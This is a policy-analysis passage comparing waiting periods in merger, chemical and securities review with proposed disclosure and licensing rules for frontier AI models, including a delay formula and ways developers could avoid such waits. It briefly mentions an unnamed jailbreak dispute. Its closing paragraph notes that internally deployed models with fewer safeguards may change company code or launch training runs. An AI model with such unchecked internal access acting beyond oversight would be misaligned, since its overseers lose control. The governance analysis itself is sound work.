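Suppose two companies file on March 1 and receive a second request on March 28. If they finish handing over their documents on September 30, they can merge after October 30 unless the agency goes to court. The companies can merge if either waiting period ends without the agency acting, but the second period cannot end until they have supplied the information.

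### How many mergers have to wait longer

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, companies reported 1,944 deals that could have drawn a second request. The agencies issued 41, or 2.1 percent. The annual rate ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 percent over the previous nine years.

The agencies opened an initial investigation into 189 deals, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return*. For the other nine in ten deals, the waiting period ended without an investigation.

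The agencies can also end the wait early for harmless deals. The American Action Forum, a think tank, notes that they suspended this practice in February 2021 and restored it four years later. They granted 76 percent of requests for early release in fiscal 2020 but 29 percent in fiscal 2025. The later figure probably understates how willing they are now, because the fiscal year began four months before the practice returned. The suspension shows that officials can lengthen the wait for harmless deals without a change in the statute.

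Preparing the filing takes time too. In February 2025, the agencies introduced a longer form, which they expected to raise the average preparation time from 37 hours to 105. Companies apparently rushed to file before the change, reporting 213 deals in February and 75 in March. A federal court in Texas has since struck down the form.

A&O Shearman argues that the longer form did not lead the agencies to find many more suspicious deals, since the rates of investigations and second requests hardly changed. This is weak evidence, because the form applied for only part of the year and the agencies' leadership changed at about the same time. Those rates also would not show whether the extra information helped officials clear some deals or investigate others better.

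### How long a second request takes

The statute provides for two 30-day waiting periods, but investigations with a second request usually take most of a year. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) puts the average at 9.1 months for investigations that ended in the first half of 2026. The average was over 12 months in 2025 and regularly under eight before 2015.

Another law firm, Dechert, reports similar figures. *Significant* investigations that ended in the first nine months of 2026 took an average of 10.1 months (*DAMITT Q3 2026* (2026)). The 2025 average was a record 12.3 months, raised partly by one investigation of more than 23 months, and the median was 11.6 months (*DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026)).

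These averages rest on few cases. Dechert counted only 13 investigations in the first nine months of 2026, and Akin can include only second requests that the companies or the agencies made public. Dechert also counts from the deal's announcement, and Akin appears to do the same, so the averages include some time before the companies filed anything.

Companies spend much of the wait collecting documents. The second 30-day period can't start until they have substantially complied with the request for documents, which often takes months. A company can shorten the wait by working faster, and has a strong reason to if it wants the merger.

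Companies also often agree to wait longer than the law requires. A model agreement that the Justice Department published in July 2026 offers a quicker first decision to companies that hand over the most important documents first. Within 35 days, the department will decide whether to close the investigation, narrow it or require everything. If it requires everything, the companies must wait 60 days after complying instead of 30, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's New "expedited Consideration" Merger Review Framework*. They also promise not to merge during a lawsuit, even without a preliminary injunction.

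Merging companies may prefer to give officials more time, because officials who run out of time might sue rather than let a suspicious merger through. Companies that file a delaying amendment with the SEC make a similar choice. In both cases, the law lets the company proceed if the agency does not act, but the company gives up that right because it wants the agency's cooperation.

Federal officials allow most mergers that receive a second request. Of the 16 disclosed investigations that Akin counted in the first half of 2026, 14 ended with the deal allowed, including seven after a settlement. The companies abandoned the other two deals.

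### Going to court to block a merger

If an agency still objects when the second waiting period ends, it has to ask a court to block the merger. The companies can defend the deal before a judge, who may rule against the agency.

The FTC won one such case that it filed in 2025 and lost another. It persuaded a judge to stop Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, a rival developer of a heart valve device, and the companies gave up the deal. But another judge refused to stop GTCR, a private equity firm, from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. In its report, the FTC still counts the second case as a partial success, because the lawsuit prompted the companies to sell part of a competing coatings business.

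The two cases took 157 and 250 days. Dechert puts the average for the previous ten years at 216 days, so a company has to keep its deal alive for about another seven months to get a decision. Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) advises companies to allow about ten months for a significant investigation and another six to twelve if they want the option of fighting in court. A buyer's financing may expire before then, so some companies might abandon a merger that a judge would have allowed.

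A court can also block a deal permanently. In 2026, after a seven-day trial, a judge permanently barred Henkel, which makes Loctite adhesives, from buying the maker of Liquid Nails, its main competitor (Legal 500's *Global M&A Trends* (2026)).

A merger can still be illegal after the waiting period ends. In June 2026 the Justice Department closed its investigation of Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. California and 11 other states sued a month later to block the deal, and the companies settled.

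### New chemicals before and after 2016

Under section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, also from 1976, a company that wants to make or import a new industrial chemical has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days beforehand. The notice includes the chemical's identity, its expected uses, the amount the company plans to make and any safety data the company has.

For the first 40 years of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company could start producing a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA if the agency had not acted. The EPA could extend the review or restrict the chemical, but it had to justify doing so. A chemical that nobody had examined properly could therefore go on the market.

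Congress reversed this default in June 2016. The EPA must now make a formal determination about a chemical's risks before anyone can manufacture it, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. If the EPA finds that the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, the company can start manufacturing it. Otherwise the EPA must impose restrictions, which may include a ban or a requirement for more testing.

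The law still has the 90-day deadline, which used to limit how long a company waited if the EPA did nothing. Now, if the EPA misses the deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company still can't start production.

The GAO found in February 2023 that the EPA typically met its 90-day deadline for determinations on new chemicals less than 10 percent of the time, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025).

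In early 2026, the EPA was reviewing 446 new chemicals. Of these, 409 had been under review for more than 90 days, and 307, more than two-thirds of the total, for at least a year. These figures come from the American Chemistry Council, which lobbies for chemical manufacturers and says the delays threaten American innovation.

The council's figures make a typical review look slower than it is, because they count only unfinished reviews. A chemical that takes three years to review stays in the count much longer than one the EPA clears in 60 days. The GAO's figure doesn't have this problem, because it measures how often the EPA met the deadline.

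### Did the new default cause the delays?

Several other things changed in 2016 or were already slowing the EPA down. The same amendments required it to evaluate chemicals already in use, starting with ten, by set deadlines. The GAO found that the amendments increased the agency's workload. Senior EPA managers told the GAO they were confident that hiring and a reorganization would help, so the agency was also adding staff and reorganizing while it learned the new rules.

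Companies may have caused some delays by sending incomplete notices. When a company sends new information during a review, the EPA may have to redo part of its risk assessment. Manufacturing Dive reports that one manufacturer told the GAO it was unsure what to submit because the EPA's guidance dated from June 1997. Some companies also wanted the EPA to hire more reviewers and explain its process better.

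It is hard to say how much the duty to make a determination slowed the EPA's work, because a before-and-after comparison of review times would also include the effects of staffing, guidance and the new work on existing chemicals.

Suppose the EPA needs 200 days to review a chemical. Before 2016, the company could start after 90 days unless the EPA extended the review or intervened. Now it has to wait all 200 days. A shortage of reviewers therefore delays more companies, where it used to let more chemicals reach the market without a full review.

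Under the old 90-day limit, the EPA could extend a review, and companies sometimes agreed to suspend one, perhaps because they expected the EPA to restrict the chemical otherwise. Reviews of worrying chemicals could therefore already take longer than 90 days, and the 2016 reform probably made the most difference for chemicals that the EPA would once have let through without a decision.

The reform also gives companies a better reason to produce safety data. A company with little evidence about its chemical could once hope that the 90 days would run out before the EPA objected. Now it can't start until the EPA makes a determination, and missing evidence can lead to restrictions. This is information-forcing in Karkkainen's strict sense, since the company supplies information to escape a ban. But the incentive is weaker if the company doesn't know what the EPA wants, or if it would still have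 to wait a year even with good data.

### Delay in every filing and delay in suspicious cases

A fixed waiting period delays harmless and dangerous activities equally. The 30-day wait for mergers applies to nearly every reported deal, and most of those deals never lead to an investigation. But the wait may not delay a deal if the company needs the month anyway to arrange financing or hold a shareholder vote.

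A second request delays only the roughly 2 percent of deals that worry officials. Those deals tend to be large. In fiscal 2025, 32 of the 41 second requests were for deals worth more than $500 million.

Even so, the routine wait may account for more delay in total. If all 1,944 deals waited the full 30 days, the total wait was about 58,000 days. If the 41 second requests each added nine months, they added about 11,000 days. The real difference is smaller, because some deals had a shorter waiting period or early release. The routine wait is also spread over many companies, while a second request can delay a single company by most of a year.

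Before the 2016 chemicals reform, the EPA could concentrate on worrying chemicals and let the 90 days run out for the rest. Now a company with a harmless chemical also needs a determination, so it too has to wait if the EPA falls behind.

Share offerings fall between these two systems. The 20-day rule imposes a short wait on most filings, while stop orders affect only companies that the SEC suspects of poor disclosure. A delaying amendment lets the SEC decide how long the wait lasts, but the company can remove the amendment.

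A waiting period gives an agency time to act, but what the agency can do depends on its other powers. The SEC can insist on better disclosure, an antitrust agency can ask a judge to block a deal, and the EPA can itself restrict a chemical.

| | Shares: Securities Act | Mergers: Hart-Scott-Rodino Act | New chemicals: section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the company file? | A registration statement | Forms from the buyer and the seller | A notice with any safety data it has |
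| How long is the waiting period? | 20 days, but companies going public normally switch it off | Usually 30 days; after a second request, 30 more once the companies comply | 90 days |
| What if the agency is silent? | Sales can start, unless a delaying amendment is in place | The merger can go ahead | Before 2016, production could start; now it stays unlawful |
| Who can stop it? | The SEC, for inadequate disclosure | A court, if the merger may substantially lessen competition | The EPA, because of the chemical's risks |
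| How long does it take in practice? | Usually about four weeks to the first comments | About a month for most deals; 9 to 12 months on average with a second request in 2025 and 2026 | More than 90 days in over 90 percent of cases, as the GAO found in 2023 |
| What delays nearly every filing? | The 20-day rule, or the wait for the SEC to accelerate | The first waiting period | The 90-day review before 2016; now the wait for a determination |
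| What delays only suspicious cases? | Refusal orders and stop orders | Second requests and lawsuits | Extended reviews, testing requirements and restrictions |

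## Why lawmakers chose disclosure

American companies have to wait for regulators to review a new drug before they sell it, a share offering before they sell to the public, and a new chemical before they make it, so lawmakers had precedents for requiring the same of AI developers. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all chose not to make developers of frontier models wait for such a review. They may have done so because nobody knows which models to refuse, or because regulators lack the staff to decide. Other possible reasons are that licensing might violate the right to free speech, that the federal government is fighting state AI laws, and that AI companies preferred disclosure.

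### No agreed test for refusing a model

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), one of the best-known arguments for licensing, acknowledges that licensing could come too early. It suggests that developers might need a government license to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. Fines might come too late, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards against misuse are unreliable and models spread quickly. A development license would also cover models that a company uses internally or that thieves steal before release. Aviation has a precedent for this, since an experimental aircraft in the United States needs a special certificate before anyone can test it.

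Anderljung and colleagues made a case for licensing, but they thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Tests for dangerous abilities were still mostly improvised. They wanted governments to invest in standards, testing methods and expert staff first. They thought governments could start collecting more information immediately, so their argument also supports beginning with disclosure.

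In "An FDA for AI?" (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argued that drug-style approval is a poor fit for frontier AI for reasons beyond immature tests. The product a regulator would approve is hard to define, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms. They expected better testing and experience with other AI rules to help.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that car regulators can design a crash test to imitate real crashes, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer finishes it. Developers also update their models often, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new license. Guha and colleagues also questioned how dangerous the models were, because they found that Wikipedia gave much the same leads on creating a pandemic as chatbots had given students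 in an MIT exercise. The chatbots were from 2023, so the comparison is poor evidence about the models of 2026.

A regulator could still test for a few specific dangers, as the NSA does for hacking. But the dispute over the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak showed that there is no agreed standard for passing.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would postpone approval requirements until the risks grow. It also notes that companies already do a lot of planning and internal checking before a large training run. A government review conducted at the same time might therefore add little delay.

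Congress regulated drugs before there were agreed tests for them. It passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 after an untested drug solvent killed more than 100 people (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026, *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*). The act required companies to submit evidence of safety, but they could sell a drug after 60 days if the FDA had not objected. Congress began to require approval in 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects in Europe, and the FDA developed many of its standards for drug trials later. AI has not yet caused a comparable disaster, which may explain the absence of an approval requirement at least as well as the lack of agreed tests does.

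### Staff and deadlines

An approval system needs a secure way to examine models and enough qualified experts to test each one and reach a decision before the model is out of date. The FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, according to figures that Guha and colleagues cite. If a review of GPT-5.6 had started in June 2026 and taken that long, it would have ended in April 2027, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

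In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) call approval requirements a sound policy, but they think slow administrative procedure could be the largest obstacle. Congress would also have to pass a new law, because courts are unlikely to let an agency claim such an important power under an existing one.

The regulators' staffing is hard to compare directly. The EU's AI Office had only 36 people in its evaluation unit in July 2026. California divides the work among three bodies, none of which is mainly an AI regulator. The Attorney General is building AI expertise in his office, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026). New York's new office does not start work until 2027. The federal government probably has the most technical skill, at the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but neither has a general power to refuse a model.

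A legislature that wanted an approval system could pay for one. New York will charge large developers for its new office's costs, and the FRONTIER Act would use private reviewers that the companies hire. Some AI products already go through a licensing system. The FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024. But those devices have a specific medical purpose, which makes them much easier to test than a frontier model.

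Regulators need experts for disclosure too, to decide what companies should report and to check whether it is true. A shortage of staff is therefore a weak reason to expect disclosure to work better than approval. But it is a good reason for a cautious legislature to prefer disclosure, because companies can still release models when regulators have not read their reports.

### Licensing as a restraint on speech

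A *prior restraint* is a government rule or order that stops people from speaking or publishing, instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. If releasing a model counts as speech, a law that requires a license before release could be a prior restraint.

The closest precedent is about encryption. In the 1990s, federal rules required Daniel Bernstein to get an export license before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. A trial court decided in 1996 that Snuffle's source code was speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. That decision is not binding because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it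 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before that group ruled.

Mark and Scher doubt that the reasoning in *Bernstein* would protect a model's weights. Programmers can read and discuss source code, whereas weights are billions or trillions of numbers that only a machine can use. Training algorithms have a better claim to protection because engineers write them in readable code. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a model. Users could therefore argue that blocking a model restricts their own speech, much as taking away a printing press would.

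Even if a model's release counts as speech, the government might be able to require a license. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that officials could review films before cinemas showed them, but only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to stop a film, and proved there that the law allowed the ban. Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a licensing system for AI if it has adequate procedures.

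If courts applied *Freedman* to AI, a system like the EPA's chemical review, where a company may wait a year for an answer, would be hard to defend. A fixed waiting period after which the government has to sue, as in merger law, would be easier to defend. Anthropic's draft bill comes closer to *Freedman* than the FRONTIER Act does, because the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. But courts might not apply *Freedman* at all to a law that restricts dangerous abilities instead of ideas.

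The First Amendment is therefore more a reason to design a licensing law carefully than to avoid one. There is also little evidence that it decided the outcome in the states, since Newsom's veto message and Hochul's criticism of the RAISE Act were based on other objections.

### The easier test for disclosure

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, but courts give it more leeway to make businesses describe their own products. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no fee" services to say that clients might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, the state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Some courts have accepted aims other than preventing deception.

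In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the use of the easier First Amendment test for required disclosures. California had ordered licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to display a notice about free or low-cost abortions and other services that the state offered. The Court refused to apply the easier test because the notice did not describe the clinics' own services and abortion was a controversial subject. The Ninth Circuit relied on similar reasoning in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), about a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. It held that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give their opinions on contested political questions.

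xAI is testing these limits with a lawsuit against another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a generative AI system. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as where the data came from and whether it includes personal information. xAI argues that the law unconstitutionally compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

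In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 during xAI's lawsuit. He reasoned that the summaries, like other product information, help people choose between models, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He also found xAI's claims about trade secrets too general. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, according to Mondaq. Bernal decided only that xAI was unlikely to win and did not rule that the law was constitutional. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

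The challengers won at least in part in both *NIFLA* and *X Corp.*, so Whitmer and Rashkovich overstate the case when they write that courts have "consistently rejected" arguments like xAI's. SB 53 probably falls between the law in *X Corp.* and AB 2013. A test result is a fact about a product, but a developer could argue that it is giving an opinion on a controversial subject when it states the point at which its model would pose a catastrophic risk. California could reply that the developer chooses its own thresholds and only has to disclose them. Disclosure is legally safer than licensing, but the Ninth Circuit's decision could make it less safe.

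### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to push back against state AI laws. The order works through lawsuits, agency guidance and money, and makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains that the order does not cancel any state AI laws.

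The order required Attorney General Pam Bondi to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. She set it up on January 9, 2026. Her memo listed the grounds for suing, including that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal rules override it (CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*).

The clearest sign that this pressure works comes from Colorado. A 2024 state law required developers of AI systems used in decisions such as hiring to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to disclose how they did so. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the law would force it to change its Grok model's output. Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the case and separately claimed that the law encouraged discrimination, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s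 ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

On May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a law based on notices to replace Colorado's earlier AI law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy that cited the earlier law as an example of one that federal law might override, although Colorado had already repealed it (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

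Colorado legislators already had doubts about the law, however, and had postponed it in August 2025, several months before the executive order. The lawsuit probably sped up the rewrite but may not have caused it.

The order also came too late to explain SB 53, which Newsom had signed in September. An earlier threat, a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, had already failed on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. Illinois Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires yearly audits, six months after Bondi created the task force.

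Federal pressure does not clearly favour disclosure over approval, either. The order tells the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally make developers disclose information. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill, HB 286, and considered it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It had cleared a House committee with no votes against it, but it died in the Senate.

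In August the Justice Department backed xAI in another case, a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). The administration has therefore opposed a ban, a duty of care and a disclosure bill, so a state could not count on avoiding a fight with Washington by choosing disclosure.

The pressure may also weaken. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Representative Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, plans to bring it back. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may act faster than Congress.

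### What AI companies asked for

Some companies once asked for licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported licensing requirements in Senate testimony in 2023, as *Certified Safe* (2024) notes in arguing for approval. *Frontier AI Regulation* also had co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not speak for their employers. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which did not require a license, and said that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before Newsom signed it.

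In New York, Hochul's rewrite gave AI companies the kind of bill they had asked for. This is much stronger evidence of their influence than records of meetings, donations or lobbying spending, which don't show whether the companies changed a bill's text. The rewrite does not prove that Hochul acted because of the companies, since she could have wanted to match California anyway.

The evidence for industry influence in California is less direct. OpenAI and other companies opposed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it, but he gave his own reasons and later signed a bill that covered many of the same companies.

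Industry groups also lose some lobbying fights. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, and he signed it. CCIA's main complaint is that companies have to follow different rules in different states. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). A single national licensing system would also give companies one set of rules, so this complaint does not explain why lawmakers preferred disclosure.

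Lawmakers may also have wanted to protect competition. Guha and colleagues warn that licensing favours established companies, which can afford the process more easily. They cite a study's estimate that bringing a new drug to market has a median cost of $1.141 billion. If they are right about licensing, we would expect large AI developers to support it and their smaller rivals to oppose it. That would fit Altman's testimony but not OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a milder bill. Disclosure adds little burden for the large developers, because they were already doing much of it voluntarily.

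By 2026 some companies were asking for more than disclosure. OpenAI called for mandatory testing before release, and Anthropic drafted a bill that would let a judge halt a model. In September, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies still bargain over the details, though. Anthropic, for example, has reportedly disagreed with senators.

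### The same choice in Europe

The EU also lets developers release frontier models without approval. The First Amendment and Executive Order 14365 have no force there, so lawmakers can make this choice without either. The EU went further than the states by letting the Commission restrict or withdraw a model. American free-speech law is unlikely to explain that difference, since the bills that the California and New York legislatures passed, before the governors intervened, allowed injunctions.

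A shortage of staff is also a weaker explanation in Europe than it seems. The EU settled the main terms of the AI Act in 2023, before the AI Office existed, so lawmakers could have planned for a larger office. Industry influence is a plausible explanation, because France and Germany opposed binding rules for these models and had promising developers of their own, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. But the two governments' interest in protecting those companies does not prove that the companies changed the law.

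| Explanation | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain science | Fits California best: Newsom asked for more evidence, and SB 53 collects it | Fits partly: providers must test their models, but they decide which risks are acceptable |
| Too few staff | Undecided: plausible, with little direct evidence | Explains slow enforcement better than the original choice |
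| Free speech | Undecided: a reason for caution, but no sign that it was decisive | Does not apply |
| Federal pressure | Came too late for SB 53; may have sped up Colorado's rewrite | Does not apply |
| Industry influence | Good evidence in New York, inference in California, weak in Illinois, which added audits | Undecided: plausible, but an inference |

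## What a disclosure duty would need before it could delay a model

A disclosure duty can delay a project even if no official has the power to approve it. For example, merging companies usually have to wait 30 days after filing their forms, although the agencies need a court to block the deal. No state AI law imposes a waiting period like this on developers, but a legislature could add one.

### Five conditions

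The older disclosure laws that cause delay suggest five conditions:

1. The company has to file before it goes ahead.
2. It may not go ahead until some time after filing.
3. The law sets a standard for an adequate filing.
4. Someone can judge the filing against that standard in time.
5. An authority can stop a company that goes ahead anyway, or doing so costs the company a lot.

A disclosure duty can dependably delay a model only if the developer must file early and is banned from going ahead in the meantime. The ban can come from another law, as in environmental review, where a mine already needs a permit. It must also be enforced by either a power to stop the developer or a costly penalty.

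A law can impose a fixed delay without a standard or a reviewer. If developers had to file a report and wait 30 days before release, a developer that filed late would launch late even if nobody read the report. But safe and dangerous models would wait equally long. To hold back only the dangerous ones, the law would need a standard, a competent reviewer, and a way to extend the wait or block the release. One way is to treat a lack of response from the reviewer as a refusal, as the law on new chemicals now does.

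Without a standard, a company could also start the clock with an almost empty filing. Khan (2026) describes a workable duty in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of an OpenAI proposal with the same title. The law would specify what each report must contain and in how much detail, require developers to give a regulator a confidential unredacted copy, and name someone to settle disputes over redactions. Khan considers such a duty the easiest part of a federal law to set up, because SB 53 and the EU code already provide templates.

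A developer's failure to meet its disclosure duties for one model could also delay its next one. Anthropic (2026) included this among several enforcement options in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. Under this option, an agency could bar a developer from deploying further models until it had published its missing reports or corrected an inadequate outside evaluation. The bar could also apply if the evaluator had too little time or access.

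The table applies the five conditions to the release of a model:

| Law or proposal | Filing before release? | Wait after filing? | Standard for the filing? | Review before release? | Stop power or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | Yes, an auditor's certificate | Until the auditor signs | Compliance with the bill | Yes, by a private auditor | Release unlawful without the certificate |
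| SB 1047 as passed | Yes, a safety protocol | No | Required contents | No | Court order |
| SB 53 | By launch day | No | Required topics | No | Up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Yes, a safety protocol | No | Required contents | No | Court order; up to $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | By launch day | No | Required topics, "in detail" | No | Up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | By launch day | No | Required topics | No, but a yearly audit | Up to $3 million |
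| EU AI Act and code | By launch day, or up to 15 business days later | No | Detailed justification of the risks | Only if the Commission chooses | Commission can restrict the model; up to 3 percent of turnover |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes, whatever the department requests | Perhaps, until the tests end | Full compliance with requests | Yes, but no pass mark | Release unlawful without cooperation; at least $1 million a day |
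| FRONTIER Act | By launch day | No | Minimum requirements for frameworks | No, but reviews at least every six months for the largest developers | Emergency order or court order; up to $1 million a day for disclosure breaches |
| OpenAI's June proposal | Yes, the model itself | Until the evaluation ends or its deadline passes | No pass mark | Yes, by a federal center | No power to block release |
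| Anthropic's draft bill | Reports on new models; timing not public | None reported | Not public | Regular outside reviews | A judge can halt the model |

The laws already adopted do not require a wait between disclosure and release, but a very small legal change could add one. California could create a 30-day waiting period by replacing "before, or concurrently with" in SB 53 with "at least 30 days before".

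### Calculating the delay

How long a waiting period delays a release depends on when the company files. Count the days from any convenient starting point. *F* is the day the company files, *W* is the waiting period, *E* is any extension and *R* is the day the company planned to release the model. Then:

**delay = max(0, F + W + E − R)**

The "max" means that the delay is never less than zero. A company whose wait ends early simply launches on the planned day.

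Suppose a company plans to release a model on day 60 and the waiting period is 30 days:

| Filing day | Extension | Wait ends | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | None | Day 45 | None |
| 50 | None | Day 80 | 20 days |
| 50 | 60 days | Day 140 | 80 days |

The company avoids delay if it files by day 30 and gets no extension. With a 60-day extension, it would launch 45 days late even if it filed on day 15.

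SB 53 has no waiting period, so a developer whose model is ready on day 60 can file its report and launch that same day. The duty delays the launch only if the report is late. For example, if the developer doesn't finish the report until day 70, it launches 10 days late.

The company can't file until it has a model to test. If it files on day 20 and finishes testing on day 40, a 14-day wait doesn't delay release, a 30-day wait delays it by 10 days and a 90-day wait delays it by 70. The 90-day and 30-day waits come from the draft and final versions of the June 2 executive order, and some companies wanted 14 days, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. The order is voluntary, so these are the delays a compulsory version would have caused.

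The formula assumes that the length of the wait is known. If a model needs approval and the law sets no deadline, *W* is however long the authority takes. If the company has to correct its filing and the clock restarts, *F* becomes the day of the corrected filing.

### When the reviewer runs out of time

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most capable models before public release. The center could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it responded. If the center missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

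Khan argues that an evaluator that can't withhold permission isn't really a gate. Khan is right that the evaluator couldn't block a launch, but the proposal would still make developers wait, apparently until the evaluation ended or the deadline passed. With a 30-day deadline, a company that planned to launch on day 60 but submitted its model on day 50 would launch up to 20 days late.

Khan's criticism of automatic permission after a missed deadline is more serious. The busier the center was, the more models would reach the public without a finished evaluation. Khan suggests either funding the center well enough to keep up or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The extension would protect the public from a backlog, but companies would wait longer because the government was short of staff. Since the extension would be limited, they would at least know the longest they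 could have to wait.

A backlog isn't inevitable. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, few enough for the government to evaluate their models itself instead of building a network of private assessors. Testing a model also takes much less computing power than training one. Khan expects hiring experts to be the bigger difficulty, because AI companies pay them far more than the government does.

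### How companies would adapt

Most companies would probably start by filing earlier. A developer could submit a nearly finished model on day 25 and keep training it during the wait. The reviewer would then examine a different model from the one customers got. A legislature could restart the waiting period after any important change, but then companies would have a reason not to fix problems they found during it.

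Developers could also avoid a waiting period by splitting a large upgrade into small ones. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) requires a new report for a changed model only if the change is substantial, and a large developer's own framework describes how the developer decides this. That freedom matters little while the report can appear on launch day, but it would be valuable to developers if each report started a 30-day wait.

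A fixed threshold could miss a large total improvement if the law compared each update only with the one before. Suppose a developer must file again when a model's score on a test improves by 10 percent, and it releases ten updates that each improve the score by 4 percent. The last version would score 48 percent higher than the original, but no update would have required a new filing. If the law instead compared each update with the last version that officials reviewed, the third update would require one.

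Anthropic's framework has a similar weakness. It would require a new system card for a model that is "materially more capable" than any the developer has already deployed, so a series of small improvements might not require one. The developer's six-monthly risk reports would show the total change but wouldn't delay any of the updates.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. If New York added a waiting period, a company from another state might withhold a new model from New Yorkers for a month and launch it everywhere else. New Yorkers would miss the model's benefits that month and gain little protection, because a criminal in another country could still use it to attack a New York hospital. If the company published the weights, people in New York could probably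 get copies too.

A national waiting period would be harder to avoid, because few American developers would want to give up their home market. They could still launch abroad first unless the law also covered foreign releases.

### Delaying training and internal use

Suppose an extension moves a finished model's release from day 60 to day 140, and the developer planned to start training the next model on day 70. The developer can still start on day 70, using the unreleased model to write code and analyze experiments, unless it first needs revenue from the release or information about how customers use the model.

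*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often use model versions with fewer safeguards internally, including "helpful-only" versions trained to comply with any request. Some internal systems may also be able to change the company's code or launch training runs. The paper describes internal use as "upstream" of public releases because the models a company uses today help determine what it can release later.

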